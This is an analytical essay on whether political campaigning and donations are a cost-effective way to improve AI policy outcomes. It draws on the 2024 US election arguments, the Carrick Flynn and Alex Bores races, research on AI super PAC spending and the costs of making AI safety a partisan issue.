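In complex cases we may be unable to justify any particular value of q. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person would then hold a set of probabilities. If the set runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected gain lies anywhere between −20% and +20% of the stakes. Making the stakes a thousand times larger multiplies both ends of that range by a thousand but leaves it just as unclear whether helping does good or harm. Evidence that moved the set to between 0.52 and 0.65 would settle the question, because the expected gain would then be between 4% and 30% of the stakes.

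Greaves compares several rules for acting on such a set of probabilities. A liberal rule permits any option unless another option beats it on every probability in the set. With probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, it permits voting for either candidate or staying at home. A restrictive rule forbids an option if another beats it on even one probability, so it forbids all three. She finds it more promising to treat it as indeterminate whether each option is permissible, since this best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. But she notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these choices without paralysis. She leaves open how serious the problem is.

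### The two sides in 2024

The 2024 presidential election is a good test, because people with similar aims argued for opposite candidates and put their reasons in writing. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote an essay arguing that an effective altruist should prefer Donald Trump, though he isn't an effective altruist himself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

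1. Voters should judge by the effects on people's welfare, including future people's, and set aside the distaste that educated Americans feel for Trump.
2. Innovation matters most in the long run, because gains in productivity compound.
3. Trump would be better for innovation. He would loosen controls on drug prices and cut taxes on investment, and his first administration ran Operation Warp Speed, which produced COVID vaccines in record time.
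4. AI could outweigh all of this, and the next president may be in office when AGI arrives.
5. Republicans would handle AI better. Theirs is an ideological party that can act on a theoretical danger, while Democrats answer to interest groups that would concentrate on bias and resist reform.
6. If the first country with AGI may gain a decisive advantage, that country should be the United States and not China.

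Someone could accept the first, second and fourth steps and still vote for Kamala Harris. If AI matters most, the case depends on the fifth step, an inference from the kind of party that supports a government to how that government would act.

A group of volunteers made the opposing case in the Effective Altruism Forum post that attributed the 2020 result to 42,918 votes. They argued that Trump's attempt to overturn that result should disqualify him, and that fewer people would restrain him in a second term because he planned to make it easier to dismiss up to 50,000 civil servants. They also expected the next president to govern during a decisive period for AI. They thought the candidates' current positions on it mattered less than whether each would change their mind when new evidence arrived. They expected Harris to continue Biden's AI safety policies, and Trump to revoke Biden's executive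 order on AI and listen to supporters who wanted faster development.

Their evidence about Harris was thin. In November 2023 she had said that AI could endanger humanity's existence, but she then immediately asked whether it is not "existential for him" when a pensioner loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. One reader thought nobody who feared extinction would talk like this. Another suggested she was building support for regulation by starting with harms people already knew about.

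The two sides disagreed most about state capacity, character, democratic norms and AI regulation. Hammond hoped that outsiders would break up institutions that had stopped working, while the volunteers feared losing the officials who knew how to run them. Hammond thought character mattered only where it changed results, while the volunteers did not trust Trump to act well in a crisis. The volunteers based their concern about democratic norms on the events of January 2021, while some of Trump's defenders saw a greater threat to freedom in left-wing social pressure and politicised regulators. The two sides disagreed about whether AI regulation should build on Biden's policies.

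In *AI Under Trump?* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hammond told the host, Nathan Labenz, that getting AI policy right could easily outweigh every other domestic issue. Labenz agreed but said he would vote for Harris, because he thought Trump would inflame relations with China, take unnecessary risks and encourage people to see AI's benefits as something to hoard. He said Trump might prevent small conflicts but create the conditions for a very large one.

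Labenz accepted Hammond's point that the worse you think our prospects are, the more willing you should be to gamble on an unpredictable leader. Suppose such a leader is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a good future by 20 percentage points, within the limits of 0% and 100%. If the chance is 5% under a conventional leader, it either rises to 25% or falls to zero, an average gain of 7.5 points. If it starts at 95%, it either rises to 100% or falls to 75%, an average loss of 7.5 points. Labenz had often put the chance of disaster at "5–95%", so the argument could support either candidate. He responded by arguing that competent, stable leadership could move us towards the safer end of that range, but this assumes much of what he and Hammond disagreed about.

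### The predictions two years later

The forecasts that held up best were about things a candidate had promised. The volunteers expected Trump to revoke Biden's AI order on his first day, and he did. They also mentioned that the America First Policy Institute, a group linked to Trump, favoured letting AI companies regulate themselves, but they didn't know how far he agreed. His 2025 policy was close to self-regulation. In 2026 he moved towards early government access and outside audits, which counts against the view that he would not respond to new evidence.

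Forecasts about China were less accurate. The volunteers thought that Trump disdained international coordination, and Labenz thought he was far too inclined to cut economic ties. American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025, but Trump soon lowered them. He later approved sales of advanced chips to China and agreed to a dialogue on AI, though nobody yet knows whether that dialogue would help in an emergency.

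Hammond said that people planning for a second Trump term took AGI seriously, and an accord on "super intelligence" suggests that the administration now does. His claim that Republicans are less influenced by interest groups looks weaker because the head of Meta reportedly supplied some of the accord's language. The chip sales also seem to conflict with his wish to keep China behind.

Hammond's forecasts were more clearly wrong on medicine, which even one of his critics considered his strongest subject. In May 2025 Trump signed an order to lower American drug prices to those in other rich countries, much the same policy Hammond had feared from Harris. In August, Trump's health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind Operation Warp Speed had helped deliver.

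Richard Hanania, a commentator who had also argued for Trump, gave up on him sooner. According to *Three months in evaluating three rationalist cases for Trump*, Hanania called his vote a mistake and concluded that people should judge politicians by their populism as well as their ideology. The post says in his defence that financial markets had not anticipated this either.

The volunteers' most serious warning, that Trump might try to stay in power after 2028, has not yet been tested. He said he would accept his party's defeat in the midterms, but his own office was not at stake. No one can observe how Harris would have governed, either. She might have kept Biden's order and still failed to get a law through Congress, or she might have responded to the events of 2026 much as Trump did.

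Even a perfect forecast of policy would not show which side was better. A voter could have known that Trump would revoke Biden's order without knowing whether this would make an AI takeover more likely. For 2028, it seems reasonable to give some weight to explicit promises and candidates' records in office, and much less to theories about what each party is like. On AI policy alone, I expect few people could justify a q far above one half.

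### Choosing a side anyway

A voter can reasonably choose a side while uncertain about q. If one candidate has defied court orders or tried to change a vote count, the voter may reasonably conclude that every plausible value of q is above one half, even without being able to say which AI policy is best.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill's list of possible ways to improve futures in which humanity survives, gives a more general reason to care who is in charge. One item is to empower responsible actors, by which he means people who are cooperative, humble, competent, emotionally stable and not seeking power for themselves. Voters, journalists, investors and researchers choosing where to work can all do this. The same leaders may decide many questions during the transition, so better leaders could improve the answers to all of them.

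MacAskill illustrates the point with a model that seems to favour putting one person in charge. Suppose that the value of the future is the product of our scores on five challenges, and that each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the scores are independent, the expected value is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If a single decision-maker gets the same score on all five, the expected value is 1/6, more than five times as high, although the average score on each challenge is unchanged. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but urges caution, because centralised power has a terrible record. The advantage also depends on how good the ruler is. If the ruler's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.72, an average of 0.36, the advantage disappears.

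MacAskill also warns that people are bad at recognising who is responsible, particularly when they conclude that they themselves are. Power may change their aims or attract flatterers.

### Abstaining

A person whose probability q that a given candidate is better ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 may prefer to abstain. This avoids backing the worse candidate, but it is the best option only if the expected gain from taking part is smaller than the value of what the person gives up to do so. Suppose that value is 1% of the stakes, after the stakes are multiplied by the small chance that one person's effort changes the result. Abstaining is then best only when q is between 0.495 and 0.505. For any other q, backing one of the candidates would be better, though the abstainer can't tell which. If the value given up is more than 20% of these reduced stakes, abstaining is best across the whole range.

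Higher stakes weaken the case for abstaining, but they don't show which side to support. People who abstain from a contest between candidates can still work on rules that would protect them whichever candidate wins.

### Aims that many value systems share

Wei Dai wants humanity to avoid committing itself to any detailed set of values until it has thought much more carefully. In an exchange with Dai, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that, extinction risk aside, this leads to something close to the priorities of classical liberals: resist expansionist powers, uphold democracy, protect free speech, and give later generations more options through economic growth. He doesn't think this is a coincidence. Because we can't trace all the effects of our actions, he thinks we should often follow rules that seem good from many points of view, even if we don't know exactly why they work.

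Dai was not convinced. He wants moral change to depend less on status games, which is not a standard liberal aim, so he thinks the overlap on other points might be accidental. Ngo also accepts that many such rules fail when the danger is extinction, though fewer than people think.

People with different values can share these aims. A socialist, a libertarian and a religious conservative all have reason to fear permanent rule by their opponents. MacAskill makes a similar point about the United States and China, arguing that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The two have the same expected size, so someone who values every slice equally would be indifferent between them. The argument persuades only people who care more about getting a reasonable share than about getting everything.

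Several items on MacAskill's list fit this approach. He suggests requiring military AI to come from more than one provider and having several branches of government oversee it. He also suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and these took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. MacAskill admits that groups could waste a great deal competing for influence as each renewal date approaches.

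People who share an aim may still disagree about how to achieve it. To stop autocracies from dominating the world, MacAskill suggests removing needless regulation of AI developers in democracies or restricting exports to rival countries. He also suggests treaties with China and slower development. Hammond could have cited the first two suggestions in support of his position, and the volunteers could have cited the other two. MacAskill expects many of his ideas to turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

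### Neutral rules and partisan effects

In 2024, the peaceful transfer of power was an argument against Trump, though the principle sounds neutral. After losing in 2020, he had pressed state officials and his own vice-president to help overturn the result. A group that campaigned on this issue would have helped Harris, whatever its members thought of her other policies.

Enforcing a rule can look like breaking it. In December 2023 Colorado's highest court removed Trump from the state's primary ballot under a constitutional provision that bars insurrectionists from holding office. Supporters of the ruling thought the court was defending democracy, and opponents thought it was denying voters a choice. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in March 2024.

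Retaliation is even harder to judge. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts to gain up to five seats, and California's voters responded by approving a map that favoured Democrats. Someone committed to fair districts could oppose both maps, but if only one party gives up its map, the other keeps its extra seats.

A watchdog can be impartial without criticising both parties equally often. Suppose two parties have the same number of opportunities to break a rule, and one breaks it 30% of the time and the other 10%. A watchdog that reports every violation will make three-quarters of its complaints about the first party, and one that insists on equal numbers of complaints will be biased. The choice of rules is a greater danger, because people who already dislike a party can pick the ones it tends to break. They can guard against this by publishing their standards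 before a dispute arises, including some that their own side finds inconvenient. People who support shared aims can therefore at best have neutral reasons for doing so, and their support will often help one party more than the other.

### Whether better democracy leads to better policy

Most democracies could represent their voters better. Forethought's list of possible reforms includes approval voting, in which people may support as many candidates as they like, and citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. MacAskill notes that such methods have existed for decades, but hardly any major institution uses them because changing how people vote also changes who has power.

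Better representation does not guarantee better long-run decisions. Well-informed voters may still prefer lower taxes now to protection for people not yet born. Someone who improves elections in order to get a particular AI law may still not get it.

A better reason to protect elections is that they let people correct mistakes. Suppose that the country chooses between two policies, and that the choice is right with probability q. Later voters reverse a wrong choice 60% of the time and a right one 20% of the time. The chance of ending up with the right policy is then

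0.8q + 0.6(1 − q)

If q, the chance that the first choice is the better policy, is 0.5, the chance of ending up with the better policy is 70%, compared with 50% if the first choice were permanent. Keeping the choice reversible helps even if nobody knows which policy is better, as long as later voters undo mistakes more often than successes. They must also still have the power to reverse the choice, which they would lose if AI systems were already enforcing it.

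With these numbers, keeping the choice open helps only if q is below 0.75. If the choice really were right with probability 0.9, reversibility would lower the chance of a good result from 90% to 78%. Parties that are very sure they are right therefore have a reason to make their victories permanent, and rival parties are often equally sure.

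## What political engagement achieves and costs

Someone who has correctly picked the better side still has to estimate how much their help would change the outcome. Even in an enormously important election, one more vote or donation may hardly affect the result.

### One vote

In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated the chance that a single vote would decide a US presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be needed to win the Electoral College by the chance that the state's vote would be tied if it were needed. Using forecasts based on state polls a week before the 2008 election, they got about 1 in 10 million for New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and an average of 1 in 60 million for the whole country.

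Suppose a state has a 3% chance of deciding the presidency and, if it does, its margin is equally likely to be any number of votes up to 150,000 either way. The chance of an exact tie in that case is about 1 in 300,000, so the chance that the state both decides the presidency and ties is 3% of that, or about 1 in 10 million.

Such a small chance can still justify an hour at the polls. If electing the better president is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, it is worth $34 billion in total, and a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the election is worth $3,400. For a voter who is only 60% sure of having picked the better candidate, the (2q − 1) allowance lowers this to $680. At the national average chance of 1 in 60 million, the figure for the same voter is about $113. Nearly all of this benefit goes to other people, so only voters who care about them will find the argument persuasive.

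Past margins can make a campaign look easier than it is. Supporters of election work cite the margins of 2000, 2016 (77,744 votes) and 2020 (42,918 votes). At $1,000 per vote, closing the 2020 gap would have cost $43 million. But nobody knew beforehand which three states would matter, so a campaign would have had to spend in every state that might be decisive. Gelman, Silver and Edlin's estimates account for this because they use only what forecasters knew before the vote.

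### What campaign money buys

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on persuasion with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends canvassers, letters or phone calls to a random selection of voters, and researchers compare these voters' choice of candidate with that of similar voters the campaign left alone. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect in general elections was zero.

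Researchers found that campaign contact in general elections persuaded voters only in two rare cases. Campaigns sometimes changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect when measured immediately, but the effect faded. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to decide.

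These experiments measured which candidate people chose, not whether they voted. Supporters of election work claimed in 2024 that a net vote in a swing state cost between a few hundred and several thousand dollars with the best-tested methods. That is compatible with Kalla and Broockman's result if the methods mostly get existing supporters to the polls. They also suggested mobilising Americans abroad, who vote at about a tenth of the domestic rate. But these supporters were trying to recruit help, and their cost figures are for the best methods. A donor who pays for ordinary television advertising in October should expect far fewer votes per dollar.

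### A donation of $1 million

Here is an illustration for a donor who gives $1 million to help one side in the 2028 presidential election. The expected benefit, as a share of the transition's outcome, is

chance of changing the result × share of the difference left at the transition × stakes × (2q − 1)

In the middle case, a net vote costs $1,000, so the donation yields 1,000 net votes, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The 35% share and the 10% stakes (40% × 25%) come from the earlier middle estimate of how much depends on that election.

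| | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the result | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.033% | 17 |
| Share of the difference left | 21% | 35% | 45% | 2 |
| Stakes | 1% | 10% | 35% | 35 |
| Allowance for picking the wrong side | 2% | 20% | 50% | 25 |

The middle column gives an estimate of 7 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.7 millionths of the transition's outcome. The stakes affect the estimate most, followed by the allowance for picking the wrong side. That allowance is the only factor that can make the donation harmful. At q = 0.4, the middle estimate stays the same size but becomes negative. The date of the transition matters much less over this range. The estimate is about 30,000 times larger when every factor is high than when every factor is low.

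Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety and policy would reduce existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 10⁻⁸ per $1 million. If we count a share of the transition's outcome as worth the same as an equal share of existential risk, which is generous to politics, the middle estimate for the campaign is 70 times better than their figure, and the low one is about 12 times worse. Their figure is a deliberately cautious minimum, so the campaign would probably compare less well with a good research project than these ratios suggest.

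### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

In 2022, Carrick Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district. Many effective altruists supported him, hoping he would make pandemic prevention his main cause in Congress. The Biden administration had proposed a $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, but Congress had funded hardly any of it. According to a comment on the forum post *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, few politicians opposed the plan, but nobody in Congress treated it as a core issue, so one determined member might have got it through.

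Most of the money came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried founded. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.) It spent $10,452,690 supporting Flynn and $935,705 opposing his main rival, the state representative Andrea Salinas, according to federal records in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. No committee had ever spent so much on a candidate in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022).

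A second committee, Justice Unites Us, spent another $846,000. It said its purpose was to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, but up to then it had spent money only on Flynn, who is white. Its only donor was Protect Our Future, but voters could not learn this until after the primary. In its first report, the committee listed a health care group as a donor. The group denied giving anything, and the committee blamed a typo.

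House Majority PAC, which usually helps Democrats against Republicans, promised about $1 million more. Bankman-Fried had given it $6 million. Willamette Week's *Candidates for Oregon's New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing* (2022) reports that Senator Jeff Merkley, the campaign arm of the Hispanic Caucus and six of Flynn's rivals objected. Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) reports that Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections.

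Flynn came second of nine candidates, with half as many votes as the winner, Salinas. Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)* gives Salinas 26,101 votes (36.8%) and Flynn 13,052 (18.4%). Flynn's own campaign spent $1,147,786, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*. If House Majority PAC spent what it promised, total spending in support of him was about $14.4 million, or $1,100 per vote.

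*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, written just after the result, suggests that the information from the race may have been worth more than the campaign cost. It also concludes that the intelligence and selflessness that impressed Carrick Flynn's supporters did not matter much to most voters. Other effective altruists were less impressed. One replied that ten minutes of reading about how to run for Congress would have taught most of these lessons. A Democratic strategist could have pointed out in advance that Flynn had weak local ties, little political experience and a sponsor whom many voters distrusted.

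Even an obvious lesson is useful if people act on it, and the next prominent candidate AI safety advocates supported was a sitting legislator with a record on the issue.

### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a computer engineer and state assemblyman, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. When he ran for Jerry Nadler's open seat in Manhattan, he became the main target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light federal regulation of AI instead of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of the network's first two advertisements attacked Bores, while the other supported a Texas Republican and did not mention AI directly.

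Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, helped Bores. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had $125 million and Public First's main committee had $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

Committees that support AI regulation spent about $19 million backing Alex Bores, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). His chief opponent, Micah Lasher, had no large AI donor but had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39.1% of the vote to Bores' 35.0% (AInauten, *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*).

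This was not clearly a victory for either side. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Lasher had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. On election night he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Bores, but the winner also supported AI regulation. Public First had spent even more backing Bores, whose rival would probably vote much the same way on AI. Bores might have brought technical knowledge that Lasher lacks, but that matters much less than the difference between a supporter of regulation and an opponent.

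The committees may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about winning this seat. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that it would punish them for regulating AI without the industry. Public First wanted to show that it would protect them. NOTUS' *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Bores agreed about his opponents' motive, saying in his concession speech that powerful people had decided to make an example of him.

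The threat doesn't seem to have worked. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won an election for the Utah state senate after criticising the industry's spending. Nathan Calvin, of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, but Calvin is on Bores' side, and the $19 million must also have helped make Bores known.

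After the race, Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future because many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The gift was three times what the network spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

### What the committees' results can show

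By November, Public First had spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed had won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided. NDTV Profit notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its record may partly reflect giving money to people who would have won anyway.

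Winners may also ignore their donors, and well-funded candidates may lose. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI laws that its funders oppose. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee put $4.8 million into the Senate campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*).

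Both networks seem to have believed that their money would do more in primaries. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that Leading the Future thought primaries gave it a better chance to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of federal records showing that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. This fits Kalla and Broockman's findings, though according to the same analysis, the public's hostility to AI may also have made the industry cautious.

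Flynn and Bores both lost, but two losses are weak evidence of the average effect of outside spending. Suppose each would have had a 30% chance of winning without it. If the spending had no effect, both would lose 49% of the time. If it raised each candidate's chance to 50%, a large effect, both would still lose 25% of the time. Two losses are therefore only about twice as likely if the spending had no effect as if it had a large one. The races are also famous partly because so much spending failed to win them, and the candidates, rivals and districts had little in common.

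According to a comment in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, political scientists doubt that donations change election results much, but are more hopeful about their effect for little-known candidates. A committee would learn more about this from one experiment than from another well-known defeat. It could randomly choose which neighbourhoods receive its advertisements, then compare their votes with those in the other neighbourhoods.

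### A primary, a general election or policy work

The same formula gives a rough comparison of three ways to spend $1 million. The numbers are illustrative, and those for the primary and the policy work rest on much less evidence than those for the presidential race.

| | Presidential election | House primary | Non-partisan policy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the result | 0.01% | 2% | 1% |
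| Share of the difference left | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| Stakes | 10% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Allowance for picking the wrong side | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected benefit, in millionths of the outcome | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The money is more likely to change the result of a House primary, because far fewer people vote and persuasion works better there. The 2% may be too high, since it implies that $19 million raised Bores' chance of winning by 38 points. But one member of the House decides very little. The stakes in the table are a 30% chance that the rival would act differently, multiplied by a 0.1% chance that this member's choices settle the outcome. If the rival is someone like Lasher, the 30% becomes 5% and the benefit falls from 1.2 millionths to 0.2 millionths.

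One advantage of policy work is that laws last longer than terms of office. Another is that judging a specific text is easier than predicting everything a politician will do. Its weakness is the 1% chance of success, which could easily be 0.1% for a bill with strong opponents.

The three results differ by a factor of three, but some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A donor should therefore give more weight to the particular opportunity than to the ranking. An exceptional candidate running against an opponent of all regulation could be worth more than a mediocre policy group, and an exceptional policy group could just as easily be worth more than a mediocre candidate. The table also leaves out the harm political work can do.

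### What political work can cost

Political engagement could make AI safety one party's cause, which would matter most for laws that need votes from both parties. Suppose a bill passes only if the leaders of both parties accept it, and each has an independent 50% chance of accepting. The bill then has a 25% chance of passing. If a partisan campaign raises the chance for one party to 65% and lowers it for the other to 35%, the bill's chance falls to about 23%. If the first party could pass the bill alone, the same campaign would raise the bill's chance from 50% to 65%.

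In the new Congress, most AI bills will need votes from both parties. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats have 56, so they must persuade at least four Republicans to pass an ordinary bill, and more to override a veto. Advocates who spent the autumn attacking Republicans may struggle to get meetings with the ones whose votes they need.

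Trying to be bipartisan does not guarantee success in both parties. Public First backed candidates from both, and its winning Republicans include Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. But UA.News reports that several of its Republicans lost and that it did better with Democrats. Its allies in Congress may now look partisan because of who happened to win in a Democratic year.

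Campaigning can also distort people's judgement. Supporters have reasons to exaggerate a candidate's strengths and keep quiet about his faults. A commenter under *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention*, which encouraged donations to Flynn, was fairly confident that such posts worsened discussion among effective altruists. (In 2022 a person could give a candidate up to $2,900 for the primary and $2,900 for the general election.) The commenter suspected that supporters could have been honest without hurting the candidate, but knew that many disagreed. If readers can't tell whether a recommendation is a sincere estimate or an advertisement, they will eventually trust the author less on other subjects too.

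Opponents may respond by spending more. In Oregon, Salinas used the super PAC's spending to raise money for her own campaign. Willamette Week's *Super PAC Spending on Oregon's New Congressional District Up to $1.37 Million* (2022) quotes a February 2022 fundraising email that began, "It's even worse than we thought." Kovacevich argues that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not lobbied for state AI laws. If opponents add 60 cents for every dollar that advocates spend, and the money is equally effective on both sides, each dollar has the effect of 40 cents. If they add more than a dollar, the spending harms the advocates' cause.

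The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic's critics and the industry's investors had reasons to enter politics anyway, and Brockman's cancelled donation shows that a fight can also reduce an opponent's funds. But OpenAI's employees were angry about the attack on Bores, so advocates can't count on causing such a reaction by spending more.

Large donations can make a cause look like an attempt to buy power. Flynn wanted to prevent pandemics, but reporters asked whether Bankman-Fried wanted influence over the regulation of cryptocurrency. Shortly after the primary, Bankman-Fried said he might spend $1 billion on the 2024 elections. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Anyone who had associated pandemic prevention with his money now had another reason to distrust the cause. The AI committees have a similar problem. Public First wants stricter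 rules, but much of its money comes from an AI company that those rules would affect. Voters who resent the industry's influence may see little difference between the two networks.

American law also bars charities with 501(c)(3) status, to which donations are tax-deductible, from supporting or opposing any candidate. They may lobby within limits. Under the test many charities choose, one that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. Social welfare organisations, under section 501(c)(4), may lobby freely and do some campaigning, but gifts to them are not deductible. Many advocacy groups run one organisation of each kind.

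Under these rules, a donor whose deductions save 35 cents on the dollar can give a charity about $15,400 for the same after-tax cost as a $10,000 campaign gift. The rules also make charities cautious about things the law permits. For example, the law allows a charity's analyst to publish a comparison of the candidates' AI policies, but a nervous board may prefer to publish nothing.

### The argument over political neutrality

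Many effective altruists keep party politics out of their public work, and some have begun to question this. One of them accepts that most people in the movement should stay non-partisan, but argues that they underestimate the drawbacks of silence. In this view, people who never discuss elections in public make worse plans for what the winners will do. The large cuts to American foreign aid in 2025 surprised most of the movement, although a member who spent an hour or two on the question in September 2024 had predicted significant cuts.

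This suggests that the remedy is better political analysis, which costs much less than a campaign. Some people in the same discussion went further and said they should have tried to stop Trump from being elected. A sceptic replied that their largest funder was already among the top ten donors of the 2024 cycle, and that the whole movement's effort would still not have changed the result and would have antagonised the winner. The expected benefit could still have been positive, since even a small chance of changing a presidential election is worth a lot. But the sceptic is right that the effort was much more likely to antagonise Trump than to defeat him.

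*Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (Kuperman 2026) argues for taking part in elections. The essay replies to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that only strict, worldwide legal limits on AI can prevent extinction. Kuperman asks how anyone expects to get such limits without a political movement. Congress often fails to pass popular measures if its members' seats are not at risk. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and since 1999 more have opposed the Cuban embargo than supported it, but the federal marijuana ban and the embargo both remain. Kuperman argues that politicians will not act on a complicated danger like AI until they fear losing their seats over it. Opponents of regulation have already decided to spend heavily on elections, so staying out would leave electoral influence to them.

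The examples show that public support is often not enough. They are weaker evidence that a campaign by AI safety advocates would supply what is missing. The embargo has lasted partly because a minority of voters in Florida cared about it intensely. Few voters care that much about AI so far. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other.

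Kuperman proposes that Dustin Moskovitz run for president. A commenter objected that a plan with a 10% chance of getting whichever major candidate wins to accept a treaty against superintelligence would be ten times as good as a plan with a 1% chance of electing someone who certainly would. Kuperman answered that advocates can do both, and that politicians won't take the first plan seriously without the publicity of the second. But advocates can do both only if they have enough money and staff and the campaign doesn't offend the politicians they hope to persuade.

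The head of an AI policy think tank makes a related argument for non-partisan work. He thinks the main obstacle is that officials don't believe in the danger, since many good safety measures already exist but governments have not required them. By his count, about 40 members of Congress, or about 7%, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The field has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks officials need to hear the same warning many times from independent people. He admits that his organisation would benefit if donors agreed.

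He supports his case with Greenblatt's estimates, which put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if today's efforts continue and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since reduced his estimate of the difference. Because the figures concern what a great deal of political will would achieve, they show that the outcome is important but not how much closer one more advocate would bring it.

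Critics fear this approach could backfire. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks that acting early could commit governments to bad rules, and he has less faith in the US government's competence than the think tank's head does. Richard Ngo warns that raising the alarm without a concrete proposal can encourage people to start new AI companies or join a race. Advocates can answer Ngo by asking for something specific, such as incident reports. Ball's objection is harder to answer because it depends on how likely AI takeover is. Someone who puts that risk at 50% will accept a clumsy law that someone who puts it at 1% would reject.

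Advocates of political action also reply that AI will become partisan whatever they do. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that a populist movement is coming anyway and that reformers should try to direct it. Recent events partly support the claim that AI will become partisan. In December 2025, Gold reported that nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2026, the share was seven points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Many Democrats then ran against technology companies in the midterms on their own initiative. Miller and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey promising to send the companies large numbers of subpoenas.

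If AI would become partisan anyway, campaigners are responsible only for the polarisation they add. Suppose AI safety has an 80% chance of becoming a party issue by 2029 without a campaign and a 90% chance with one. The campaign's expected harm is then one-tenth of the harm full polarisation would do, which a promising candidate might well justify.

But "AI" covers several issues, and they need not all become partisan together. Democrats and Republicans in Congress are far apart on data centres but fairly close on safety. A campaign that wins votes by attacking data centres could make incident reports and safety tests partisan too. Those measures might otherwise have won the support of the four Republican senators a bill needs.
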